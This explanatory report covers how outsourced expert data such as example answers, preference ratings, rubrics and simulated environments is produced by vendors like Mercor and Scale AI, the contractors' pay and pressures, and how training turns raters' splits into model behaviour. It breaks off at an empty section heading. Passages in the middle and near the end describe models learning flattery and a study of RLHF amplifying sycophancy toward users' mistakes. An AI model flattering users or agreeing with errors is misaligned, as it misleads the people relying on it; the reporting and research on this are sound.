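# How outsourced expert data shapes the values of frontier AI models

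## What data do people write for AI models after pretraining, and who supplies it?

In pretraining, the first stage of building a large language model, a developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant. Someone who types in a medical question may get back five more medical questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the model into an assistant that answers people or an agent that does tasks on a computer.

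Much of the data used in post-training comes from people paid to write or judge text. The labs that build the strongest models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of others) buy a great deal of it from data vendors, companies that recruit and manage people to make training or test data. Most of these people are contractors, and many are doctors, lawyers, bankers or other professionals. Labs pay for their expertise, but the data also reflects their opinions on how careful, frank or reassuring an assistant should be, and those opinions are one source of a model's values.

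### One medical question, four kinds of data

Suppose a user writes: "My father is 71 and started a new blood-pressure tablet last week. He has felt dizzy twice when standing up. Should he stop taking it?"

The simplest thing a lab can buy is an example answer. A physician writes the whole reply to the question, explaining that the tablet is probably lowering the patient's blood pressure too far when he stands, and advising him to get up slowly, phone the prescriber today before changing the dose, and call an ambulance if he faints or has chest pain. Engineers call training on such pairs of question and answer supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict text, as it did in pretraining, but this text was written for it to imitate. According to a profile of the vendor Mercor by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture-capital firm, this work ranges from experts writing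 full legal analyses or financial models to generalists with no special credentials writing summaries and everyday conversation.

People can often pick the better of two answers faster than they can write one. For a preference comparison, the model produces two or more replies and a rater (a contractor who scores or compares responses) chooses between them. For example, reply A tells the father to phone the practice today, while reply B calls the dizziness a common side effect and suggests mentioning it at his next appointment. The rater picks A, and the lab adds that choice to many thousands of others. The lab trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices, and then trains the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT's conversational manner.

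However, a choice alone shows little about why it was made. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 investigation by Josh Dzieza and Hayden Field in The Verge, describes how a model trained on preferences may learn to tell users that they have made an excellent point, which is far easier to learn than checking facts against reliable sources. Hiring domain experts as raters often produced replies that only sounded more expert.

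Rubrics are the labs' answer to that problem. A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for grading a response to a particular task. For the dizzy father, a physician might write this one:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises contacting the prescriber within a day | +8 |
| Lists the signs that call for emergency care | +6 |
| Explains that the tablet may lower blood pressure on standing | +4 |
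| Advises stopping the tablet without contacting anyone | −7 |
| Sends him to an emergency department although he has no warning signs | −3 |

The maximum score is 18. A reply that explains the cause and says to ring the prescriber tomorrow, but also sends the father to an emergency department tonight, scores 8 + 4 − 3 = 9 points, half the maximum. A person or another model can do the marking. Using a model makes it easy to mark a very large number of attempts.

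Labs keep their rubrics secret, but OpenAI released some with a medical benchmark that has nearly 50,000 criteria. *Feeding the machine* describes one of its questions, about an unresponsive neighbour. A response earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 further criteria. People in the data industry told Dzieza and Field that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run, and that it is not unusual to spend ten hours or more refining one. At ten hours each, an order of 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours. Wages alone would come to $85 million at the average of $85 an hour that Contrary Research reports for Mercor's experts.

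The newest product is a simulated work environment with a grader. In this example, the model gets a mock clinic with the father's records, a medication list, an appointment calendar and an inbox containing the son's or daughter's message. It has to find out that another doctor had already prescribed him a second blood-pressure drug, send a reply, book a call and leave a note for the prescriber. The grader is a program, or a model with a rubric, that inspects what happened. Checking only the final result is usually too crude. In *Feeding the machine*, Aakash Sabharwal, Scale AI's vice-president of engineering, gives the example of sending an email, where a grader should check more than whether the message was sent.

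People still do much of the work behind an environment. *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese report on a podcast interview with Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, gives the example of a lab whose agent fails at an oil-and-gas task. Handshake looks for people who have done that job, reconstructs the files, software and tools they work with, and designs tasks with criteria that a grader can verify. Petroleum engineers haven't left a record of their work all over the internet, as programmers have in public code and discussion forums. Some suppliers go to employers for the missing record. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) covers a Paris company that licenses corporate data and builds simulated settings from it.

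Labs still buy the older kinds of data alongside the newer ones. Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, calls the two "almost complementary".

### From the lab to the contractor

A lab places an order when it wants its model to improve at something. The vendor recruits, screens and contracts people, passes on the instructions, checks the work and delivers it. Contrary Research reports that contractors at Mercor, one such vendor, sign a confidentiality agreement and assign the intellectual property in their work before logging any hours. An order can pass through more than one vendor. In early 2024 Scale AI, itself a vendor, asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. Mercor's founders decided to sell to the labs directly after those engineers complained of missing pay. Recruiting firms can also bring workers to a vendor. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a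 miserable gig economy*, an excerpt from a 2026 report in The Verge and New York Magazine, opens with a writer who reached Mercor through an advertisement from a firm called Crossing Hurdles.

A few vendors come up most often. Scale AI, founded in 2016, grew by labelling images for self-driving cars, and its customers have included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Surge AI was founded in 2020, and its publicly disclosed clients include Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Turing was a staffing agency for software developers until OpenAI approached it in 2022 for help with training data. Handshake ran a job site for students for a decade before it opened an AI business in 2025. It sells to AI labs, though reports on its growth seldom name them. GlobalLogic, an engineering-services company owned by the Japanese group Hitachi, has supplied Google with raters for its Gemini models.

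Mercor began in 2023 by helping American start-ups hire engineers overseas. It has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the newer labs Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) adds Meta, but that relationship may have lapsed. 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), a Chinese summary of the financial documents behind The Information's report, cites a Wired report that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026, and says that the work had not resumed by July. Mercor also hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients and plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion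 as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Several competing labs use the same few vendors, and every large lab uses more than one.

Nobody has good statistics on the size of the market. *Feeding the machine* reports a rough figure from investors and insiders of more than $10 billion for 2025, nearly all of it from about five companies. Contrary Research cites an estimate of $3.8 billion for the whole data-labelling industry in 2024. The two estimates probably cover different things, though spending may have almost tripled in a year.

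Most vendor revenue figures are gross, which means they include the money passed on to contractors. Huxiu puts Handshake's AI revenue at about $1 billion a year but says that 60 to 70 per cent goes to the experts, which leaves around $300 million. Mercor pays out about two thirds of its revenue. "Annualized" figures multiply a recent month by twelve, so they can overstate what a growing company earns in a year. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced annualized revenue of $500 million in September 2025. The Information later reported gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, up 70 per cent on all of 2025, which implies only about $360 million for 2025. Mercor has still grown quickly. Foody has said that annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) quotes Mercor as saying that it pays contractors more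 than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, which is roughly two thirds of that revenue.

### From cheap labelling to paid professionals

In the early 2010s the typical data worker labelled pictures of cats and dogs for pennies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Self-driving-car companies then needed people to draw boxes around stop signs, and Scale built a platform called Remotasks to organise that work. Neither job required much education, but rating a chatbot's answers can require expertise, because only someone with medical training can reliably tell good medical advice from bad. Surge built its business on meeting that need. It recruited more selectively, checked work more closely and paid around $30 an hour.

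The larger change came when labs began to worry that ratings had stopped producing real progress. Programming was the exception, because an automatic test can check whether code runs, and a model could try repeatedly against that test until it became competent. Most professional work has no such test. According to the excerpt in beSpacific, AI companies set out to create some by collectively paying professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like. Post-training as a whole has also grown, and Huxiu reports that the top teams now devote about as much computing power to it as to pretraining.

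Meta sped up the change in June 2025, when it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale and hired away its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Rival labs doubted that Scale could remain a neutral supplier. Contrary Research says that OpenAI and Google cut ties with Scale, and Handshake saw demand triple overnight. But in September, Scale's interim chief executive said that the company was still working with Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. By then, the vendors that specialised in experts had taken much of the new business.

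In September xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, cut its data annotation team from 1,500 people to about 1,000. These were xAI's own staff, not a vendor's contractors, so the case shows what one lab wanted rather than what the market supplied. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reports that on a Thursday night the company asked the team to take tests in subjects such as coding, finance and medicine, due the next morning. On Friday night it emailed at least 500 people to say it no longer needed most "generalist AI tutor positions". It then promised to expand its specialist team tenfold. It is unclear whether it did. Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reports that xAI had paused specialist hiring by June 2026, but the article, published on an investor website, is thin evidence.

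Investors have bet heavily that the demand for experts will last. In November 2026 Mercor announced a $750 million funding round at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation in October 2025. Some of that money went to buying employees' shares rather than to new capital, and the company has not disclosed the split (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) claims a network of more than five million experts who are "getting paid" to train models. That is hard to reconcile with Mercor's other figures. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, and the daily payments of $4 million also went to 30,000 people. The five million may well be everyone who ever signed up.

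Generalists still do this work too, and the main change is in where the labs spend the most. In November 2026 the science journalist John Horgan received a recruiting message for Mercor's "Generalist Expert" network, whose members write prompts and reference answers and grade models' general reasoning. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) reproduces the message.

### Why expert work carries values

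A model's values are what it treats as good, harmful, polite or true enough to say, as seen in its behaviour. This working definition leaves open whether a model believes or wants anything, and anyone can apply it by asking a model questions and reading its answers. For example, a model needs knowledge to say that a blood-pressure tablet can cause dizziness, but whether it then tells a worried family to phone today or wait for the next appointment depends partly on its values.

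Two competent physicians could agree on every medical fact in the father's case, including the probability of a bad fall, and still write different rubrics. One thinks preventing a broken hip is worth twenty unnecessary phone calls. The other works in an overstretched clinic and has seen needless alarm harm elderly patients. If the second physician changes the penalty for an unwarranted trip to the emergency department from −3 to −9, the reply that scored 9 out of 18 will score 3, and training will push the model away from that sort of caution.

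Even tax advice, which looks more clear-cut, involves value judgments. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of 50 simulated tax environments, includes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An owner who has lived in a home for two of the five years before the sale can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax. The agent correctly answered that either date would do, but it did not mention that Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale were delayed. Surge treats the omission as a failure, and most clients would probably agree. Tax law sets the deadline, but it doesn't settle whether an adviser should volunteer what the client did not ask, or whether to do so in a line at the end or in an opening warning that she is running out of time. Contractors who write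 the criteria for such a task have to decide how much an assistant should presume to know about what a client needs, and how much discomfort it may cause in saying so.

Professional standards narrow these choices. Any colleague would agree that a doctor who ignored chest pain was wrong, and a tax adviser has duties that don't depend on temperament. But the standards still leave plenty of room for personal judgment, more in some fields than in others. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes training work as editorial work, in which people judge whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured. Two good editors will often disagree about clarity and structure. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the AI company Cohere, argues in *Feeding the machine* that reinforcement learning needs a single measure of success and works badly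 when several conflicting values have to coexist. The physician's rubric gets around this by adding the points for all its criteria into one score. The training process receives a score of 9 out of 18, which doesn't show how much reflects pharmacology and how much reflects the physician's own attitude to risk.

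## Who does the work, and what are they rewarded for?

A rubric reflects the attitudes of the person hired to write it, and outsiders know little about who these people are. The vendors' headcounts measure different things. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026; excerpted by beSpacific), which draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, gives figures for two vendors. Mercor has 30,000 contractors working in a given week, while Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, a total that may include anyone who ever joined. Handshake can reach over 500,000 people with PhDs, according to AI for Social Impact's *Deep Dive*, but these are users of its job site, and most of them may never have rated anything.

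Job advertisements give a better idea of the occupations. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, lists medical secretaries, film directors and private detectives among the people Mercor wanted. Dzieza found listings for chefs, archivists, police sergeants and rental-counter clerks, and one for experts in the humour of North American teenagers. OpenAI has reportedly worked with Juilliard music students and former investment bankers (Axios, *New gig alert*, 2025).

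The people who accept the work are a narrower group. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and artists, new graduates with advanced degrees in a bad job market, and people with full-time jobs who do this work after hours. Most of them are short of work. A doctor in an overstretched clinic has less time to write rubrics than one between jobs, so the medical judgements that labs buy may not be typical of medicine. Nobody has published data showing whether this happens.

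The fullest public account of these workers is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which reports a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States. AWU-CWA, a union for staff and contractors at Google's parent company Alphabet, ran the survey with the campaign group TechEquity. Among respondents, 52 per cent of those who gave their gender were women, and 80 per cent of those who gave their race were white. About a third reported a disability, and many valued the work because they could do it from home. A quarter relied on public assistance. The union tested the questionnaire on its own members and then spread it through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. Most respondents worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI or WeLocalize. Mercor appears only among the smaller employers, so the survey is a poor guide to the best-paid experts.

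The published results don't cover raters' politics or religion, and no vendor or lab publishes that information. There is almost as little information about class, although the figure for public assistance gives some indication of it. A rater's religion could affect how she scores an answer about assisted dying, and her upbringing could affect what she considers rude.

Information on where the workers are based is patchy. Varsha Bansal reports in The Guardian that GlobalLogic's raters for Google are mostly in the United States and work in English (*How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, 2025). SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, reports that Scale AI workers in the Philippines label data for self-driving cars, and that staff of the contractor Covalen in Dublin provide services to Meta that include AI training. None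 of these sources gives the share of a chatbot's ratings that comes from each country.

An AI interviews Mercor's recruits before they meet a person. Katya (a pseudonym), the writer who answered the Crossing Hurdles advertisement, turned on her webcam and talked to a male voice named Melvin, which asked specific questions about her résumé. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her a job if she signed a contract, submitted to a background check and installed monitoring software. Because the interviews are automated, vendors have no reason to limit how many they hold. Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three, which Dzieza says is not an unusual ratio.

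### The production line

One physician could write everything a lab needs for the question about the dizzy father, but vendors usually split the job. One contractor writes the rubric, another grades it, and others use it to mark the model's answers. Someone else writes the ideal answer, called the "golden output", and may also have to write a reasoning trace. The trace sets out every step towards that answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. The model later follows such traces when given a similar task.

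Rubric points are therefore only one way a contractor's values can reach the model. A reviewer can send the rubric back, and the person who writes the trace decides which considerations come up at all, such as whether the father lives alone.

Labs sometimes want rubrics only for tasks that their models can't yet do, so vendors pay people to write "stumpers", requests that make the model fail. One of Dzieza's interviewees tried this with inventory-management dashboards and found it very hard. Models may solve advanced physics questions but tell a traveller to change between train lines that don't connect. Writing stumpers has also become harder. A linguist who had steady rubric work for a year used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he was lucky to submit one.

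A contractor who has to produce a model failure has a reason to call a debatable answer a failure. This matters little for factual errors, such as a wrong train connection, but more for matters of taste, where a strict enough rubric can make almost any answer fail. No interviewee admitted to doing this, so whether the incentive has this effect remains a guess.

In the largest projects, workers build fictional workplaces. Mercor assembles teams of lawyers, bankers or human-resources managers, gives them email accounts and calendars, and has them produce a hundred or more documents for an invented business, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team then tries to stump a model in that setting. One worker described spending several 16-hour days making the documents.

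Experts don't always get work in their own field. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that her employer had sought biology specialists but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as everyone else. One of GlobalLogic's "super raters", the better-paid group that includes its specialists, had to check answers about astrophysics and mathematics although he knew neither subject. Until December 2024, Google let raters skip prompts outside their expertise. It then told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer at GlobalLogic, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. She told Bansal that she pictured someone newly diagnosed reading what she was editing.

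### Pay

Hourly rates vary more than fiftyfold. The range for Scale's platform Outlier comes from a lawsuit that accuses the company of promising those rates and then cutting or denying pay (New England Biz Law Update, *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*, 2025).

| Work | Reported hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US data workers, median | $15 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| GlobalLogic generalist raters, starting pay | $16 | Bansal |
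| GlobalLogic super raters, starting pay | $21 | Bansal |
| Scale AI's Outlier, as allegedly promised | $25–40 | New England Biz Law Update |
| Mercor's advertised contract roles | $20–185 | Slashdot |
| Surge AI, for start-up chief executives and venture capitalists | up to $1,000 | Slashdot |

These rates cover only part of the time people put in. In the union's survey, 53 per cent said they received no pay for the tests that qualify them for a project. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said their employer paid for such time. Some people still do well, such as a playwright Dzieza met who was making $10,000 a month.

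Many vendors cap the time for each task, which weakens the incentive that hourly pay should give raters to take longer and be careful. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that he might have to review a three-hour video in five minutes, and that if he took ten he would be paid for only five. On some Outlier projects, a task expired at its time limit and the contractor was paid nothing for it. One contractor had two hours to make a model misbehave and would have earned nothing if the attempt failed.

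On those terms, a rater does best by relying on what she can see at a glance, such as length, confidence and tidy formatting. Reply B tells the dizzy father's family that dizziness is a common side effect, which is true and reassuring. A rater has to think about falls for a minute to see that waiting for the next appointment is a bad idea, and a capped task gives her no reward for that minute.

The best-documented pay cut was on a Mercor project for Meta, where about 5,000 people tagged the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour. Workers had expected the project to last until the end of 2025, but in early November Mercor told them it was ending because of "scope changes". It then invited them to a new project, Nova, which paid $16 an hour. According to Lindsay, a graphic designer who worked on both, it was exactly the same job for 24 per cent less. Mercor had also removed the help channels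 and team leads, and workers could no longer message one another, but thousands still joined. Tagging videos involves fewer value judgements than rating medical advice, so the episode is better evidence of Mercor's bargaining power than of influence on a chatbot.

### Time limits

Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, rates Google's AI products for GlobalLogic. She told Bansal that she had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, that some involved violent or sexual material, and that the pressure led to panic attacks. Another GlobalLogic rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words. If she was comparing two responses, reading them would take about four minutes, leaving eleven to check every claim and choose between them.

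Jackson-Artis's managers first told her to put quality before quantity. Two months later a supervisor asked her to "just get the numbers done". In the union's survey, 69 per cent of respondents had to meet average times for their tasks, and more than half of those people said the times were often too short to do the work accurately.

Tasks at Mercor are longer, but the time targets also shrink. The contractor who wrote dashboard stumpers had eight hours per task, then five, then three and a half, and eventually asked chatbots for help, which every vendor forbids. On her third project, Katya had to write stumpers as well as the kind of rubrics she had written on her first, in the same time and for $8 an hour less.

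Much of this pressure starts with the labs. People in the industry told Dzieza that a lab takes one batch of data, then pauses the work to see whether the data helps. When the lab comes back with slightly different requirements, each task takes longer than the vendor's price allowed for, so the vendor cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. A rater at a GlobalLogic subcontractor recalled a manager warning the team to finish tasks faster because the company had not yet secured the project.

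### Monitoring, removal and secrecy

Many Mercor contractors work with a program called Insightful on their computers. It tracks their time to the second and prompts them to confirm they are working if they haven't typed for a few minutes. The company can deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. Vendors say they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop people from using AI.

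Reading and thinking involve little typing, so Chris, a television producer, began switching Insightful off while he read the instructions. When he went over the target time, he stopped the clock and kept working unpaid. If many people do this, the vendor's records will understate how long tasks take, and a manager who trusts those records could reasonably conclude that the target is generous.

Chris was afraid of being removed. He sometimes saw colleagues admit in the group chat that they had gone over time on a difficult task, and the next day they were gone. Contractors on Data Annotation Tech, Surge AI's work platform, often learn they have lost their job when they log in and find no tasks, which they call "the dash of death". Almost a third of the union's respondents said an employer had suspended them at some point, and only 14 per cent said the requirements for staying in good standing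 were completely clear.

Someone who can lose her income without explanation will probably try to guess what the reviewer wants. A physician who thinks the guidelines make the model too timid can say so, or she can award the points as instructed and keep her work. A former Outlier contractor with a business background said that a reviewer with no such background marked down his response. Managers advised contractors who had been marked down to raise their average with more good work instead of appealing. Raters may yield even when they officially have a say in the answer. When GlobalLogic's raters disagree, they meet to reach a consensus, but one of them told Bansal that in practice the more domineering rater bullies the other into changing the answer.

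Secrecy makes it harder for contractors to judge well. Managers refer to the lab only as "the client" and give projects codenames. Ernest, a former online tutor, marks to the millisecond when people in audio clips start and stop speaking. He assumes this helps chatbots converse naturally, but nobody has told him what it is for. A contractor who doesn't know which product she is working on has to guess whether a medical answer is for a nurse or a frightened relative, and therefore how cautious it should be.

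Confidentiality also keeps wages down, because contractors can't describe their experience to the next employer. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this silence gives the labs "pricing power".

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, replied that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. The company also says that contractors choose when and how much they work. Nobody has to accept a task, but the work available can fall short of what was advertised. The writer behind *I Work in Hollywood* joined a project advertised as 20 hours a week for two months, and got ten hours a week for two weeks before it closed without notice.

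### From hurried work to a model's values

The accounts of haste, unpaid hours and sudden dismissal are convincing because Dzieza, Bansal and the union gathered them separately, mostly from different companies, and they agree on many details. Many of the witnesses are anonymous, and contented workers have less reason to talk to a reporter, but it is unlikely that so many people invented the same shrinking timers.

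Any effect on model values is inferred, because none of the three compared ratings made in ten minutes with ratings made in thirty, or examined a model trained on either. In 2023 a contract worker at Appen, another of Google's suppliers, warned the US Congress that the pace of work would make Google's chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous", but that was a prediction.

Google disputes the connection. It told Bansal that the ratings are one of many aggregated data points that help it measure how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". GlobalLogic declined to comment. If Google's description is complete, hurried ratings don't train Gemini, but they could still affect it indirectly if Google uses them to decide which version to release. The statement covers only Google's quality raters, not the rubrics and ideal answers that other labs buy.

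How much haste matters depends largely on the kind of mistakes it causes. If rushed raters make random errors, these will mostly cancel out across many thousands of judgements, and the lab will just need more data. A shortcut that most raters share, such as preferring the longer and more confident reply, won't cancel out, and the model will learn it. A lab could test for shared shortcuts by having the same raters judge the same replies with and without a timer.

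### The lawsuits

Vendors classify many of these workers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or paid breaks. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove that she is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. A data vendor will struggle to prove the second condition, because making data is its business. Proving the first is also difficult, because the monitoring and instructions that vendors use to maintain quality are evidence of control.

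Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI contractor, sued the company in December 2024. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by the employment law firm King & Siegel, describes his allegations that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers and docked their pay when tasks overran. Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and a San Francisco court has given the settlement preliminary approval. It covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Because the parties settled, no court has ruled on whether those people were employees. Gazetteer SF reported that the federal Department of Labor had also been investigating Scale but dropped the case in May 2025, on the day another former worker filed a wage suit.

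Dzieza reports in *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* that the firm behind a suit against Scale brought a similar one accusing Surge AI of not paying workers for training and testing. Mercor faced three class actions by March 2026. One alleges that a man accepted a project and then discovered that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts or risk losing access to the platform.

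The dispute at GlobalLogic is mainly about the right to organise. In February 2025 a team leader named Levario circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. The company then introduced a new policy on "social spaces", and it fired Levario the same month he circulated the survey. A complaint covered by Fortune (2025) alleges that GlobalLogic illegally silenced workers. Levario and others took their case to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for union disputes, which The Nation (2025) described as incapacitated under President Trump. GlobalLogic later laid off more than 200 raters, according to PhoneArena's summary of a Wired report.

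Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, told Dzieza that if data workers won better terms in one place, companies could recruit in another. Mercor has already done something like this within the United States. The $16 rate on Project Nova was below the minimum wage in California and several other states, and a supervisor wrote that the company would not actively hire from them. Workers in those states who were already on the project could stay if they accepted the rate.

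## How does a contractor's judgement become a model's behaviour?

Once a vendor delivers its contractors' work, the lab uses it to adjust a model's parameters. The calculation differs for example answers, comparisons and rubrics, and this affects how contractors' opinions carry over to the model. When contractors disagree, training on example answers tends to make the model express each opinion about as often as the writers held it, while training on comparisons can make it express the opinion of a modest majority almost every time.

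### Example answers

A language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers give the model a question and the start of a contractor's answer, then adjust it to make the next piece of that answer more probable. They do this for every piece of every answer. In symbols, training minimises the sum of −log π(next piece | everything before it), where π is the model's probability.

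That sum is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the writers' answers. Suppose 62 of every 100 physicians tell the dizzy father's family to phone the prescriber today, and the other 38 say to wait for the next appointment. A model that matched them perfectly would say "phone today" 62% of the time. It would also copy the physicians' manner, such as opening with reassurance or closing with a list of warnings, because the procedure treats every word of an answer the same way.

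Imitation is limited because the model sees only good answers and gets no correction on the ones it writes itself. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a small open model that had imitated expert answers scored 20.4% on HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, while one trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. HealthBench also grades answers against physicians' rubrics, which helps the second model, but the gap is wide.

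### Comparisons

To turn raters' choices into scores, labs mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). It gives each reply a score r, and sets the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

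Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%.

The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score for a question and a reply. Engineers train it to minimise the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. This loss is large when the rater picked the reply that the model scored lower, and training then raises that reply's score relative to the other's. If 62% of raters prefer the cautious reply, its score ends up higher by ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. The difference in scores reflects how evenly the raters split, but not who preferred which reply or why.

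The formula is old but still competitive. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) used only this formula to train eight reward models on 26 million comparisons, and the best of them beat every other open reward model on seven benchmarks. Language models did most of the labelling and filtering, guided by a much smaller set of human judgements.

If training pushes the assistant too hard towards high scores, it produces strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so labs often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A number, β, sets the strength of the penalty. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL: the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the replies that the trained model writes. The ideal result of this trade-off, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference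 Optimisation* (2024) sets out, is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes reply y, π(y) is the probability after training, and ∝ means that the results need rescaling to add up to 100%. When β is small, the penalty is weak and the scores outweigh the starting probabilities.

### One question, two pools of raters

Suppose raters in group X prefer the cautious reply ("phone today") 70% of the time, and raters in group Y prefer it 30%. If a vendor's pool is 80% X and 20% Y, the cautious reply wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of comparisons. If the pool is 20% X and 80% Y, it wins 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38%.

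If the starting model writes each reply half the time, then by the two formulas, the odds of the cautious reply after training are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1 and the first pool, the odds of the cautious reply are (0.62/0.38)^10, or about 134 to 1.

| Pool | Raters choosing caution | Trained model, β = 1 | Trained model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% X | 62% | 62% | 99.3% |
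| Half X, half Y | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% Y | 38% | 38% | 0.7% |

Changing the pool of raters moved the vote by 24 points and almost completely reversed the assistant's behaviour. No rater changed their mind, and the guidelines could have stayed the same. With β = 1, the exponent is 1, so the trained model reproduces the split in the vote.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result and shows that it also holds for direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. When β is 0.01, a 51% majority leads the assistant to give the favoured reply 98% of the time.

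The example makes several assumptions, and real training breaks all of them to some degree. One is that the starting model has no preference between the replies, which is rare. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that at β = 1 the result is the starting model's preference multiplied by the raters', so the raters' split carries over unchanged only if the starting model had no preference. If it wrote the cautious reply 10% of the time, training on the first pool's judgements would raise that to 15% at β = 1 and 94% at β = 0.1. If it wrote that reply one time in a thousand, even β = 0.1 would raise it to only 12%.

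There are also more than two possible replies. The assistant could say "phone within two days", which raters from both groups might like best. The example also assumes that the reward model recovers the 62% exactly and that training reaches the ideal result, but labs work with limited data and stop training early. The 99% is therefore best read as the figure training moves toward rather than a forecast for any product.

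In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used public reward models to score replies to questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies rose, the model agreed with the mistake more often on the questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less often on the rest. This supports the claim that reward scores shape a model's behaviour, but it doesn't establish that human raters caused the scores to favour agreement.

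Some developers have dropped the drift penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a published recipe for training reasoning models, omits it because such models have to move far from where they started. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several other recipes that omit it and two that keep it. Without the penalty, the optimum is always to give the top-scoring reply, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes, so the model learns to give the reply most raters prefer every time, even if the majority is small. This does no harm in DAPO, which scores mathematics answers as right or wrong, but it would matter a great deal if a lab dropped the penalty when training on scores based on raters' opinions.

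Models' outputs do narrow in roughly this way in real training runs. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), small models pretrained on several styles of worked mathematics converged on one style during reinforcement learning. Only a strong drift penalty prevented this, and a very weak one worked no better than none.

### Random error and shared tilt

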